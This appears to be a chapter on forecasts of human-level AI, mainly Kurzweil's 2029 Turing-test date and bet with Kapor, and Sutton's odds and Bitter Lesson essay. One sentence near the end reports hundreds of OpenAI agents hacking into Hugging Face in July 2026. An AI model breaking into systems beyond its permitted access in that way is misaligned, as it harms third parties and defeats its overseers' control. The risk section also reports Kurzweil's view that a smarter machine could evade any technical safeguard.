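In his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil expected a computer to pass the Turing test between 2020 and 2070. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil narrowed the range to 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and kept that date in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

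| Book | Compute to match a brain (operations per second) | When $1,000 buys it | What 2029 brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | about 2020 | computers routinely pass apparently valid Turing tests, though people still dispute whether they equal human intelligence |
| 2005 | 10^16 | about 2020 | a computer passes the test, showing intelligence that judges cannot tell from a person's |
| 2024 | perhaps only 10^14 | already, by about 2023 | a computer passes a demanding test, and matches skilled people in most fields |

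Kurzweil got his 1999 figure by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second for each connection. By 2005 he could also use computer models of a few brain regions, such as those that locate sounds. Scaling these up to the whole brain gave him 10^14 to 10^15 calculations per second, and he used 10^16 to be safe. In 2024 he said that about 10^14, Moravec's estimate, might be enough.

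Kurzweil's hardware forecast failed by the figures he published at the time. The RTX 5090, whose $1,999 price is close to $1,000 in 1999 money, just meets Moravec's target but reaches only about 1/190 of Kurzweil's 1999 target and 1/95 of his 2005 target. If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, $2,000 would buy his brain-equivalent machine in the mid-2030s, about fifteen years late. His lower 2024 estimate of 10^14 puts the hardware back on schedule, and he had given that figure as the bottom of his range in 2005. But he adopted it only once hardware that powerful was on sale, so it can't count as a successful forecast.

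His description of 2029 has changed too. In 1999 he predicted that by 2019 there would be widespread reports of computers passing the Turing test, but that knowledgeable observers would not accept the versions of the test used. In June 2024 he told the *Guardian* that by 2029 AI would, in most respects, match the most skilled people in each field, though a few abilities, such as writing an Oscar-winning screenplay, might take some years longer. This is a much harder standard than holding a conversation. He kept to the 2029 date in interviews after his 2024 book came out.

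By Kurzweil's account, Stanford University held a conference to discuss his 1999 forecast, and most of the experts there expected human-level AI to take about a hundred years. His forecast was still an outlier in 2018, when the writer Martin Ford asked leading AI researchers for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of human-level AI. Kurzweil's answer, 2029, was the earliest.

### The hardware curve and the brain scans

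Kurzweil's argument has two parts, one about hardware and one about software. The first is that computing gets cheaper at a predictable rate, whatever technology provides it. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, describes only the fifth computing technology, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. Each technology follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all as it nears its physical limits. When engineers in the 1950s could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, they had a strong reason to develop transistors, and a new curve began. Kurzweil plotted how much computing power a fixed sum bought from the 1890 US census onwards, and found that the separate curves joined into one smooth line through two world wars and the Great Depression.

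He calls this the law of accelerating returns. He argues that progress speeds up because people use each generation of tools to design the next. He also thinks computing power grows doubly exponentially, meaning that it multiplies by some factor every year and that this factor keeps rising.

His 1999 forecast depended on that acceleration. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^12 operations per second in 2009 and 2 × 10^16 in about 2020, a 20,000-fold increase that requires a doubling about every nine months. At the actual pace of about one doubling every eighteen months, the increase over those eleven years is only 160-fold. Kurzweil was right that computing would keep getting cheaper and that a new kind of chip would take over when an older one slowed. He was wrong that the price would fall faster and faster, and this explains most of his error in the hardware date.

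Kurzweil expected the software to come from neuroscience. He predicted that brain scanners would keep doubling in resolution every year, as he believed they had been doing. Researchers would then work out the method each brain region uses, and engineers would run these methods on the new hardware. He expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's computing power by 2020 and a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, and the nine years between left time for this work. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* described the plan as reverse-engineering the human brain to build an AI that can pass as a person, and noted that neuroscientists, AI researchers and others objected to it.

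The engineers who built today's language models took only a loose idea from neurons, that many simple connected units can learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. They found by experiment which arrangements of units learned best from text. They did not copy the brain region by region from scans, and the scanning Kurzweil had forecast contributed almost nothing. In 2024 he described deep learning as re-creating the powers of the neocortex, the brain's layered outer part, and the resemblance is real but general.

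Kurzweil also made a better forecast about software, though he gave it less emphasis. In 1999 he predicted that by 2029 computers would have read all the available literature, which he saw as a way to educate a machine that already worked like a brain. Reading turned out to be most of what was needed, because large neural networks acquire their abilities largely by learning to predict text.

The hardware part of Kurzweil's argument matched what happened much more closely than the part about copying the brain, since cheaper computing did lead to more capable AI. But like Moravec, he based his forecast on when a $1,000 machine would be powerful enough to run human-level AI, and left out the computing needed to train it. A brain running at 10^16 operations per second for twenty years would perform about 6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4. If he had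 used that total as an estimate of training compute, he would have come close to the scale GPT-4 required, and could have asked when a company would pay for it.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* finds similar gaps in the argument for his better-known date of 2045 for the "singularity", when progress becomes so fast that life changes beyond recognition. He chose that year because the computing power produced in it would be a billion times that of all human intelligence today. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the singularity would require so much, since the machines he expects in the early 2030s ought to be disruptive enough. It also objects that he compares the computing power made in one year with the whole stock of human brains.

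### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. This was the first wager arranged by the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. The $20,000 stake goes to the winner's chosen charity. Kapor chose the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, and Kurzweil chose the Kurzweil Foundation (Kapor and Kurzweil 2002, *Bet 1*).

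Kapor argued that people are embodied creatures who learn mainly from experience. He thought that most of what they know about bodies, perception and feeling is tacit and has never been written down, so a computer could not get it from scanned books. Long Now's *How Hard Should the Turing Test Be* reprints his statement that human knowledge and culture are "such a broad canvas" that nobody could foresee when, or even if, a machine would fool a judge. Kurzweil answered that the hardware would be ready by about 2020 and that reverse-engineering the brain would supply the methods for using it.

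Turing had left open how long the test should last and how skilled the judges should be, so the two men had to decide. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules:

- Kurzweil and Kapor each appoint one member of a committee of three, and those two choose the third.
- The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils", people who answer as themselves or as invented characters. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation.
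- Each judge questions the computer and the three foils by text for two hours each. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all.
- Each judge decides whether each of the four is a human or a machine. The computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the four from least to most human. The computer's median rank has to equal or exceed that of at least two of the three foils.

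The computer must meet both of the last two conditions. Neither the computer nor the foils have to tell the truth about their lives, so the computer can invent a childhood.

The test is severe, and its result depends partly on chance. If a machine imitated people so well that the judges could only guess, and each named the lowest-ranked candidate as the machine, it would pass a single trial about 56% of the time. A session has at least three trials, but the rules do not specify how many the computer must pass. Kurzweil may call for extra sessions before 2029 if he pays for them, and a pass in any session wins him the bet, so several attempts would favour him. A final session takes place in 2029 in any case.

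Kurzweil's bet with Kapor is still open. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had become the first to pass the Turing test. Kurzweil rejected the claim, although he stood to gain from accepting it. Integral Options (2014) reposted his reply, in which he pointed to the terms of the bet. He had predicted in 1999 that there would be premature claims like this one, but it came five years earlier than he had expected.

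### Five minutes, fifteen minutes and two hours

Two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego made a far stronger claim. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) put four systems through a three-party test of the kind Turing had described. A judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Judges who could only guess would pick the machine half the time.

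The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They played 1,023 games, swapping between the roles of judge and hidden human. The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Some received only a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, while others also received the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture.

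Judges took GPT-4.5 with the persona for the human 73% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so they found it more convincing than the real people. LLaMa with the persona reached 56%. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa to 38%. GPT-4o, tested only without the persona, got 21%, about the same as ELIZA's 23%. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so on their own.

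The judges' questions help explain the result. In 61% of games they made small talk, and in only 12% did they test knowledge or reasoning. They did best when they typed something bizarre or tried to override the machine's instructions. Questions about human experience were among the least useful, probably because the models were trained on so much writing about love and the wind on one's face. This goes against Kapor's reasoning, because even if perhaps nobody can write down what such experiences are like, people have written enough about them for a machine to talk convincingly.

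Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, added an experiment with fifteen-minute games instead of five-minute ones. They recruited 205 people through Prolific and replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that GPT-5 passed for human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. LLaMa gives the best comparison between the two lengths, since it played both against people from Prolific. It had won 65% of its five-minute games with them, so the extra time seems to have helped the judges, though the samples are small. Among the five-minute games, LLaMa also did worse in those that ran longer.

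These results don't settle the bet. Judges in the fifteen-minute games split their time between two conversations, while under Kurzweil's rules each conversation lasts two hours. Jones and Bergen used students and paid volunteers as judges, whereas Kapor will help choose the committee that appoints the judges for the bet. A committee member who wanted the machine to fail would look for people who know how to spot a chatbot. The students, who shared campus life with the humans they were judging, were better at identifying the machine than the online volunteers were, and LLaMa won only 45% of their games even with its persona.

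The study also weakens Kurzweil's premise that passing the Turing test is evidence of human-level intelligence across the board. The judges relied mostly on style and on how smoothly the conversation went, and one cited a mistake as the reason for believing that a witness was human. Kurzweil himself says that a machine will have to hide much of what it knows to pass. Bergen concludes that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". Two hours of expert questioning would measure more than that, which is a good reason to keep Kurzweil and Kapor's rules.

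### How his other predictions scored

Kurzweil published hundreds of dated predictions besides the one for 2029, so his record is easier to check than Moravec's. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and judged 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong.

For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, recruited volunteers to judge the same predictions because he was dissatisfied with the ratings he could find. He split the text into 172 statements. Nine people recruited through LessWrong and a Reddit forum on futurology each took the statements in random order and marked them on a five-point scale from true to false. A separate group of volunteers scored them through a website called Youtopia. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's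 2019 predictions, with 105 statements and 34 judges. In 2022 the engineer Dan Luu went through Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, which covers several books and target years, and scored the 59 he thought clear enough to judge.

| Scorer | Predictions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% correct or "essentially correct" | 2% |
| Armstrong, 2013, nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% true or weakly true | 46% |
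| Armstrong, 2013, Youtopia group | the same 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong, 2020, 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 65% |
| Luu, 2022 | 59, various years | 7% | 93% |

The gap between 86% and 7% comes largely from how the predictions were scored. Kurzweil interpreted his own predictions generously. He had predicted that by 2009 people would commonly wear personal computers embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct partly because people carried iPods in their shirt pockets. He had also predicted a dozen networked computers on and around the typical body, and called this essentially correct partly because some chips now contained several processors. He gave himself credit for late developments too. He had predicted a supercomputer that could perform 2 × 10^16 operations per second by 2009, and counted this as nearly right because IBM was building one for 2012. The fastest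 machine in the world when he scored the prediction had about an eighth of that power.

Luu was strict where Kurzweil had been lenient, and scored a prediction as false if any part of it failed. For 2019 Kurzweil had predicted that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms are in wide use". Neural networks had by then transformed speech recognition, translation and image search, but genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating evolution, had not spread in the same way, so Luu marked the prediction false. Yet for a reader who wants to know whether Kurzweil foresaw modern AI, this prediction is among the most impressive on the list.

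Assessors also counted predictions differently. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel by 2009, though local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong's method counts this as two predictions, a bold one that failed and a safe one that succeeded. No one has worked out how many of the predictions an ordinary well-informed person would have got right, so none of the percentages measures skill. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance for such specific claims, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". Luu replied that the correct predictions tended to be the safe ones.

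Luu also criticised the way people use the 2020 results. The 24% figure is based on individual votes, and judges often disagreed. If one averages the votes on each statement instead, only three of the 105 come out as "true". The top-rated one was that a human underclass would still be a problem. All 34 judges agreed on only five statements, all of which they marked false. Most of these were about virtual reality so convincing that people would prefer it to meeting in person.

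Kurzweil's predictions also scored worse the further ahead he made them, with 42% true or weakly true at ten years and 24% at twenty. He made the 2029 forecast thirty years ahead. One reader of the 2020 results thought it more likely that everything takes twice as long as Kurzweil expects than that everything runs ten years late. Those rules would move the 2029 forecast to 2059 and 2039 respectively. But another reader found that he tends to overestimate changes in hardware and biology, such as chips made of carbon nanotubes, and does much better on software. In 2020 this reader pointed to machine translation and speech recognition, which Kurzweil had predicted and which came true only in the last few years of the period, when neural networks were driving both. So his overall score probably understates how well he forecast AI.

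Still, one forecaster's date deserves caution. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) used Kurzweil's 1999 book as one of five case studies and concluded that expert judgement about when AI will arrive is generally unreliable.

### 2029 beside the forecasts of 2026

In 1999 Kurzweil's date looked absurdly early to most experts. In 2026 it is close to the middle of the range, though the answer depends heavily on the definition. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and build up a record, showed these dates in July 2026:

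- 23 August 2028 for "weakly general AI", which has to pass a short Turing test, do well on a school-leavers' exam and a language puzzle, and learn a video game.
- October 2032 for the first "general AI system", which has to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and also assemble a complicated model car with a robot.

About 1,800 people had contributed to the first forecast and about 1,900 to the second. Kurzweil's year, 2029, falls between the two forecast dates. His test also falls between the two definitions, because it requires a two-hour conversation but no robot.

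Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked Metaculus users whether Kurzweil would win his bet against Kapor. In October 2025, the estimate from 525 of them was 85%. On another question that month, Metaculus (2022) showed May 2029 as the most likely date for an AI to pass a long Turing test with well-informed judges who are trying to expose it, which is seven months before Kurzweil's deadline.

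The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects a much longer wait than Kurzweil does. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute reported that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it does arrive by then, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on other questions. But the panel was forecasting a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a machine could win Kurzweil his bet while falling well short of that. The institute has also said that recent results on AI tests suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

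In a film Kurzweil made about his ideas, an AI called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029, so Kapor wins their bet, and then passes in 2033. Kurzweil argues that his vision of the future would still have proved correct, because Kapor's objection was that such a machine would take centuries or never come, not that it would be four years late. He has a point. Compared with forecasts of 2050, a pass in 2033 would be a good result for someone who wrote in 1999. But it would not vindicate his reasoning about hardware and brain scans, which had already proved wrong by 2020.

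### Dangers he expects people to manage

Kurzweil has long acknowledged the risks. His 1999 book, and a conversation with him, prompted Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, to publish an essay in *Wired* in 2000 that urged people to abandon research into the most dangerous technologies. Kurzweil answered at length in *The Singularity Is Near*, where he conceded that no purely technical safeguard can guarantee control of a machine more intelligent than its makers, because it will find a way round anything they devise. AI risk thinkers often start from the same premise.

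Kurzweil opposed a general ban on the research because he thought that only a totalitarian state could enforce it, that sick people would lose new treatments, and that the work would continue in secret among less responsible people. He did accept limits on particular dangers, and in 2005 he and Joy jointly condemned the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. For AI, he relied mainly on an open society, in which people try out each small improvement and reject the bad ones, and on a merger between people and machines. He expects AI to share human values because people will put it into their bodies and brains.

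Kurzweil's timetable creates a difficulty for the merger of humans and machines. He expects machines to match people by 2029, but he doesn't expect tiny devices to link brains to computers until the 2030s. For some years, then, machines as intelligent as people, and soon more intelligent, would exist outside anyone's brain. During that time, safety would depend on gradual trial and correction, which works only if people survive their mistakes and can still correct them.

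In 2023 Kurzweil declined to sign an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He thought its threshold was too vague to apply, and he expected developers who paused to fall behind those who did not. His 2024 book has a chapter on peril that discusses research on keeping AI in line with human intentions, including a proposal to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He remained cautiously optimistic, noting that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

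## Richard Sutton: the bitter lesson and a dated forecast

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, forecast human-level AI by giving probabilities for particular years. Moravec and Kurzweil had to estimate the brain's computing power because they dated AI by the year when a cheap machine would match it, but Sutton made his forecast without such an estimate. He is better known for an argument about which AI methods gain most from cheaper computing. He helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards for good results, and learns to collect more of them. In March 2025 he and his colleague Andrew Barto won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for this work.

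### One in four by 2030

Sutton presented his forecast to some of the people most worried about AI. He spoke on 3 January 2015 at a conference that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Elon Musk also attended, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). His slides, *Creating Human-level AI*, put the chance of human-level AI at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, with a 10% chance that it never comes, partly because humanity might destroy itself first.

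Sutton defined the event as people understanding intelligence well enough to design and create beings as intelligent as themselves. This is a demanding standard, because one could argue that a machine that matched people would not count if its engineers did not know why it worked.

Sutton showed his audience Moravec's 1998 graph of the computing power that $1,000 buys, and described a doubling every eighteen months as a "computational megatrend". At that rate, the same money buys about a thousand times as much computing power in 2030 as in 2015, and about a hundred thousand times as much in 2040. But he didn't explain why a thousandfold increase should mean a one-in-four chance, or say how much computing would be enough for training or for running. He called the odds an educated guess. He expected progress because computing was getting cheaper, but he did not calculate the dates from that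 trend.

A year later, Sutton (2016) wrote in *The Future of AI*, a lecture summary, that artificial superintelligences were "not imminent" but might well arrive within our lifetimes. In 2025, after he won the Turing Award, BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”* reported the same odds for 2030 and 2040 and tied them to the falling price of computing. If he had spread his 25% evenly between 2015 and 2030, the absence of human-level AI by 2025 should have cut the chance for the remaining five years to about 10%. Giving 25% again means that he had come to expect faster progress, unless he had always put nearly all of that probability into the last few years.

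His other statements don't clearly fit these odds. When he joined the programmer John Carmack's company in 2023, Amii, the Alberta institute that Sutton advises, said the two men aimed to develop a genuine AI prototype by 2030. Yet according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he told an audience in Singapore in June 2025 that superintelligent agents would take several decades. A prototype, human-level AI and superintelligence are different targets, so his statements may be consistent. No one can check the 2030 forecast yet, and a 25% estimate isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen.

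### The Go champion who arrived early

One forecast in Sutton's 2015 talk was that a computer would become world champion at the board game Go in 2025. He plotted the strength of the best programs by year and extended the line. The programs had improved steadily since about 2005, when programmers began adopting Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many sample games from each possible move and favours the moves that win most often. In March 2016, fourteen months after the talk, the AI company DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of his generation. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. The forecast was eight or nine years too late, depending on which match is counted.

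AlphaGo kept the tree search but added deep neural networks that suggested good moves and judged positions. DeepMind's engineers trained the networks on human games and then on games the program played against itself, using Google's money and computers. Sutton's trend line reflected earlier methods and budgets, and both changed at once. His chart already showed that a new method could break a trend, since the Monte Carlo programs had broken away from the line of older search programs. He extended only the newer line.

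Sutton had also told the same audience that deep learning, the missing ingredient, had come to dominate speech and object recognition within two or three years. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, spoke at the conference the next day, and Sutton sat on the panel. Sutton's general argument, that large-scale search and learning overtake human ideas about a problem, was a better guide to Go than his trend line.

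The miss shows how large the error can be even over ten years, with good data on a narrow and easily measured ability. Human-level AI is neither narrow nor easily measured, so Sutton was right to give a spread of probabilities for it. The miss doesn't show that people who extend trends usually give dates that are too late, since Moravec's date for household robots and Kurzweil's for a $1,000 brain-equivalent computer were both too early.

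### The essay of 2019

Sutton's blog post *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argued that general methods which make the most of computation have proved the most effective over 70 years of AI research, "and by a large margin". He had already made most of the argument in Puerto Rico, where he contrasted "design", in which engineers copy how they think intelligence works, with "meta-design", in which they write only general principles and leave the rest to be determined by computation and data. He said meta-design had worked better in the long run, though design had always appealed more in the short run.

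In the essay he starts from the falling cost of computation. Researchers usually work as if their computing power were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge of the problem would be one of the few ways to do better. But soon after a typical project ends, the same money buys far more computing.

Suppose a programmer's knowledge of chess makes a program as strong as a simpler one with ten times the computing power. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, the simpler program catches up in about five years. This holds only if the knowledge doesn't become more valuable as computers get faster, and Sutton gives several reasons why in practice it doesn't. Adding knowledge takes time away from work on methods that use computation. Researchers become attached to the approach they have invested in. Hand-written knowledge also makes programs more complicated and harder to combine with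 general methods. Finally, the world is endlessly complex, so programmers can never write all of it down.

Search and learning keep improving because they can use as much computation as is available. Search examines possible moves or solutions, and a faster computer can examine more of them. Learning adjusts a program based on examples or results, and a faster computer can process more examples and adjust a larger program. A hand-written rule about the value of a bishop in chess does not improve when it runs on a faster computer.

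Sutton's evidence is a series of cases from the history of AI. The table combines those in the slides and the essay.

| Field | What researchers built in | What did better |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | human understanding of the game's structure | deep search, which beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Go | human knowledge meant to avoid search | sample-based search from about 2006, then learning from self-play |
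| Speech recognition | knowledge of words, phonemes (units of sound) and the vocal tract | statistical models that did more computation, then deep learning |
| Vision | hand-designed detectors for edges, shapes and other features | neural networks with many parameters, trained for a long time on large data sets, from 2012 |

The pattern is real, but Sutton picked the cases, and he didn't look for general methods that used a great deal of computation and failed. Two of the four cases are board games, in which a computer can generate as much practice as it needs because the rules are known exactly. In September 2025 he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that the bitter lesson was an empirical observation about 70 years of history and need not apply to the next 70.

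In the essay, Sutton tells researchers which kind of method will win, but not when, or what the winning machine will be able to do. He notes that statistics and computation had come to dominate work on language, but does not mention large language models. He makes no claim about danger, and does not say how much improvement a given amount of computation produces, which other researchers were by then measuring as scaling laws. His dated forecast is in the 2015 slides.

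Readers have overstated Sutton's claim. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* distinguishes a soft reading, that methods that rely on computation have beaten those that rely on human knowledge, from a hard reading, that scale is all anybody needs. Sutton holds only the soft reading. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says that AI needs "fancy algorithms", provided that they scale with computation.

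### Replies from Brooks and Welling

Six days after Sutton's post, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of Roomba maker iRobot, replied in *A Better Lesson* that AI's successes had all required a great deal of human ingenuity, and that Sutton had overlooked where it was applied. Brooks made six points, some of which have held up much better than others.

Brooks's first example was the convolutional network, then the standard tool for labelling images. It applies the same small filters at every position in a picture, so it doesn't have to learn separately that a cat in the left corner is the same thing as a cat in the right. Brooks wrote that making a network learn this would increase the computation needed by many orders of magnitude. In 2020 researchers at Google tried something close to it. They cut pictures into patches and fed them to a transformer, the type of network used for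 language, which has very little of this structure built in. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images and better when trained on hundreds of millions. Brooks was right that leaving out the built-in knowledge takes more computation, but with enough data the result was better, as Sutton's argument predicts. Some researchers expect this to go further. In *Re-reading The Bitter Lesson*, linwk20 reports Vincent Sitzmann's view that learning will eventually replace even the standard geometry of cameras.

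Brooks also observed that people have to design the network and its training. They still do, but engineers now use the transformer for text, images and sound, so each problem needs much less special design than he expected.

Brooks's argument about data was stronger. A network for self-driving cars had mistaken a stop sign with tape on it for a speed-limit sign, which no person would do, because people know that stop signs are red. Brooks argued that collecting enough labelled images to teach a network about colour builds in knowledge just as much as programming it directly. Engineers have since reduced labelling by training on ordinary text and captions, but people wrote that text, and companies work hard on choosing it. ICLR Blogposts compares selecting training data to suit particular tests with the old practice of writing rules by hand.

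Brooks added that a person can learn from a handful of examples what a network needs millions to learn. The gap is still large. *Headroom for AI development* notes that the latest in the Phi series of small language models learned from 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about ten thousand times as much as a person does, and was still generally weaker than GPT-4. Brooks also warned that the cost would put AI research beyond universities and was not sustainable. The cost did put the largest models out of universities' reach, but companies have so far been willing to pay it.

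Brooks's last two points were about hardware. He wrote that some computer architects were reporting that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was lengthening from one year to twenty, and that special-purpose chips would tie engineers to one kind of network. Progress in general-purpose processors did slow, as the comparison with Moravec's target showed. But graphics chips kept improving at the old pace, and because almost every neural network relies on the same kind of arithmetic, engineers haven't needed new hardware for each new problem. Brooks's complaint about power has held up better. He contrasted the 2,500 watts that a self-driving car needed for computing with the 20 watts used by the brain. Sutton now has the same concern. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, that aims to run a trillion-parameter system on 20 watts, which Javed admits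 is impossible with current technology.

Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, had posted a reply to Sutton's essay by 25 April 2019, as den Hengst (2019) noted. Soon afterwards he discussed the relative importance of models, data and compute on the TWIML AI podcast. Of the three, Sutton's essay gives data the least attention. A system with little data needs its designer to build in knowledge that it could otherwise learn. In chess and Go, more computation produces more data. In medicine or household robotics it mostly doesn't, so built-in knowledge may stay useful for much longer there. Den Hengst defended the older, hand-built systems on other grounds. He argued that they showed what was possible, and that without practical applications the field would not have had the data sets or funding it enjoyed.

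### Why Sutton thinks language models are the wrong method

The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, wrote that large language models had proved the bitter lesson "much truer" than Sutton would have dared imagine, at least for problems of search and learning, and asked where its limits lie. But Sutton told Patel that these models, though they use massive computation, are also a way of building in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models one more case in which human knowledge helped at first and then held researchers back. A year later, in the Sequoia interview, he called them both a positive and a negative example of the lesson.

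His objection begins with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A language model learns to predict the next word in existing text. Sutton doesn't count this as a goal, because the prediction doesn't affect what comes next. The model learns what a person would say in a given situation, not what would happen if it acted. So it can't find out whether what it said was right, whereas a reinforcement learner finds out from its reward.

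He also objects that the model stops learning after training. Engineers fix its parameters, or weights, so conversations with users don't change them. A new employee becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues, which nobody could have fully taught in advance. Sutton calls this the big world hypothesis, that the world is so much more complex than any mind that an agent must keep adapting to the part it encounters.

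The alternative he described to Patel has four parts: a policy that chooses actions, a perception component that keeps track of the agent's situation, a value function that estimates how well things are going, and a model of the world that predicts what each action will lead to. The value function lets the agent learn to pursue distant goals. When a chess player captures a piece, for example, the estimated chance of winning rises, and that rise rewards the move long before the game ends. Sutton thinks the same process could guide someone through ten years of building a company.

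Present methods can't easily learn in this way because of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys what a network knew before. Sutton calls this "totally curable". He would give each weight its own rate of change, so that most hardly move, and would keep adding units with random weights, so that the network stays able to learn. He hopes to show within a couple of years that this works.

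Patel asked Sutton why one shouldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton replied that nothing in principle rules this out, but that in practice it has always gone badly because people get locked into the approach that relies on human knowledge. Go is a good test of this claim, and the result is mixed. AlphaGo started from human games and was the first program to beat a top professional, but its successor AlphaZero, which learned only by playing against itself, became stronger.

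The methods that worked in Go may not work in the real world, though. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself because it had the exact rules. A robot learning in the real world needs a day to gather a day's experience, and cheaper computing does little to speed that up, although many copies could pool what they learn. ICLR Blogposts adds that if a company trained a customer-service system on live customers, they would suffer from its mistakes. Sutton rejects simulation and synthetic data as ways around this. He calls synthetic data "a big mistake" because any program people write to generate it will be tiny compared with the world. When Sequoia's Sonya Huang objected that some newer self-driving companies train mostly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulators.

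Patel also asked Sutton what had surprised him most in his career. Sutton began with large language models, saying it was surprising how well neural networks handled language because "language seemed different". In 2026 he called their skilful use of language a "totally unanticipated" scientific breakthrough that covered perhaps a quarter of intelligence. AlphaGo and especially AlphaZero had also surprised him, and both pleased him because simple general methods had won.

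In 2015 Sutton was right that learning with massive computation would beat hand-built knowledge, and right to take human-level AI seriously. But he planned to build it by letting robots generate huge amounts of experience and learn to predict and control what they sense. The AI systems that have come closest to human breadth learned mainly from text, an approach he had not expected to work and still doesn't believe in.

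### The case against him in 2025 and 2026

Much of Sutton's criticism describes language models as engineers built them before about 2024. Developers now usually train a model on text first and then use reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it solves a problem or completes a task. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Patel argued that a model trained with reinforcement learning does have a goal, which is to get the problem right. Sutton conceded that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but said mathematics is a special case because its rules are known and the work resembles planning, while the physical world has to be learned.

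Results in mathematics have improved greatly since then. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematical problems. When Epoch launched the hardest group of them in July 2025, the best system solved about 5%. In September 2026, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version. ICLR Blogposts had earlier warned readers not to take FrontierMath results at face value, because OpenAI once had undisclosed access to the problems. Even a trustworthy score would not answer Sutton, because he had already set mathematics aside.

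Programming is harder for him to dismiss. Many different programs can meet the same specification, some well designed and some sloppy, and Patel reported that coding agents were getting steadily better at producing designs that developers liked. Sutton answered that nothing in the training method makes a network generalise well, and that researchers had adjusted the systems until they did. That may explain the progress, but it is not evidence that the progress will stop. It also no longer seems right to say that these systems have no goals, since the hundreds of OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026 were pursuing something, whether or not one calls it a goal.

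His point about learning after release has held up better. Javed named only two commercial models that update their weights from use. Both are made by the coding company Cursor, and they learn from thousands of users at once rather than from one person's work. Language models can take in new information during a conversation, and companies store notes about users, but neither changes the weights. Each new generation has still been much more capable than the one before, so fixed weights haven't stopped progress so far, though nobody knows whether they eventually will.

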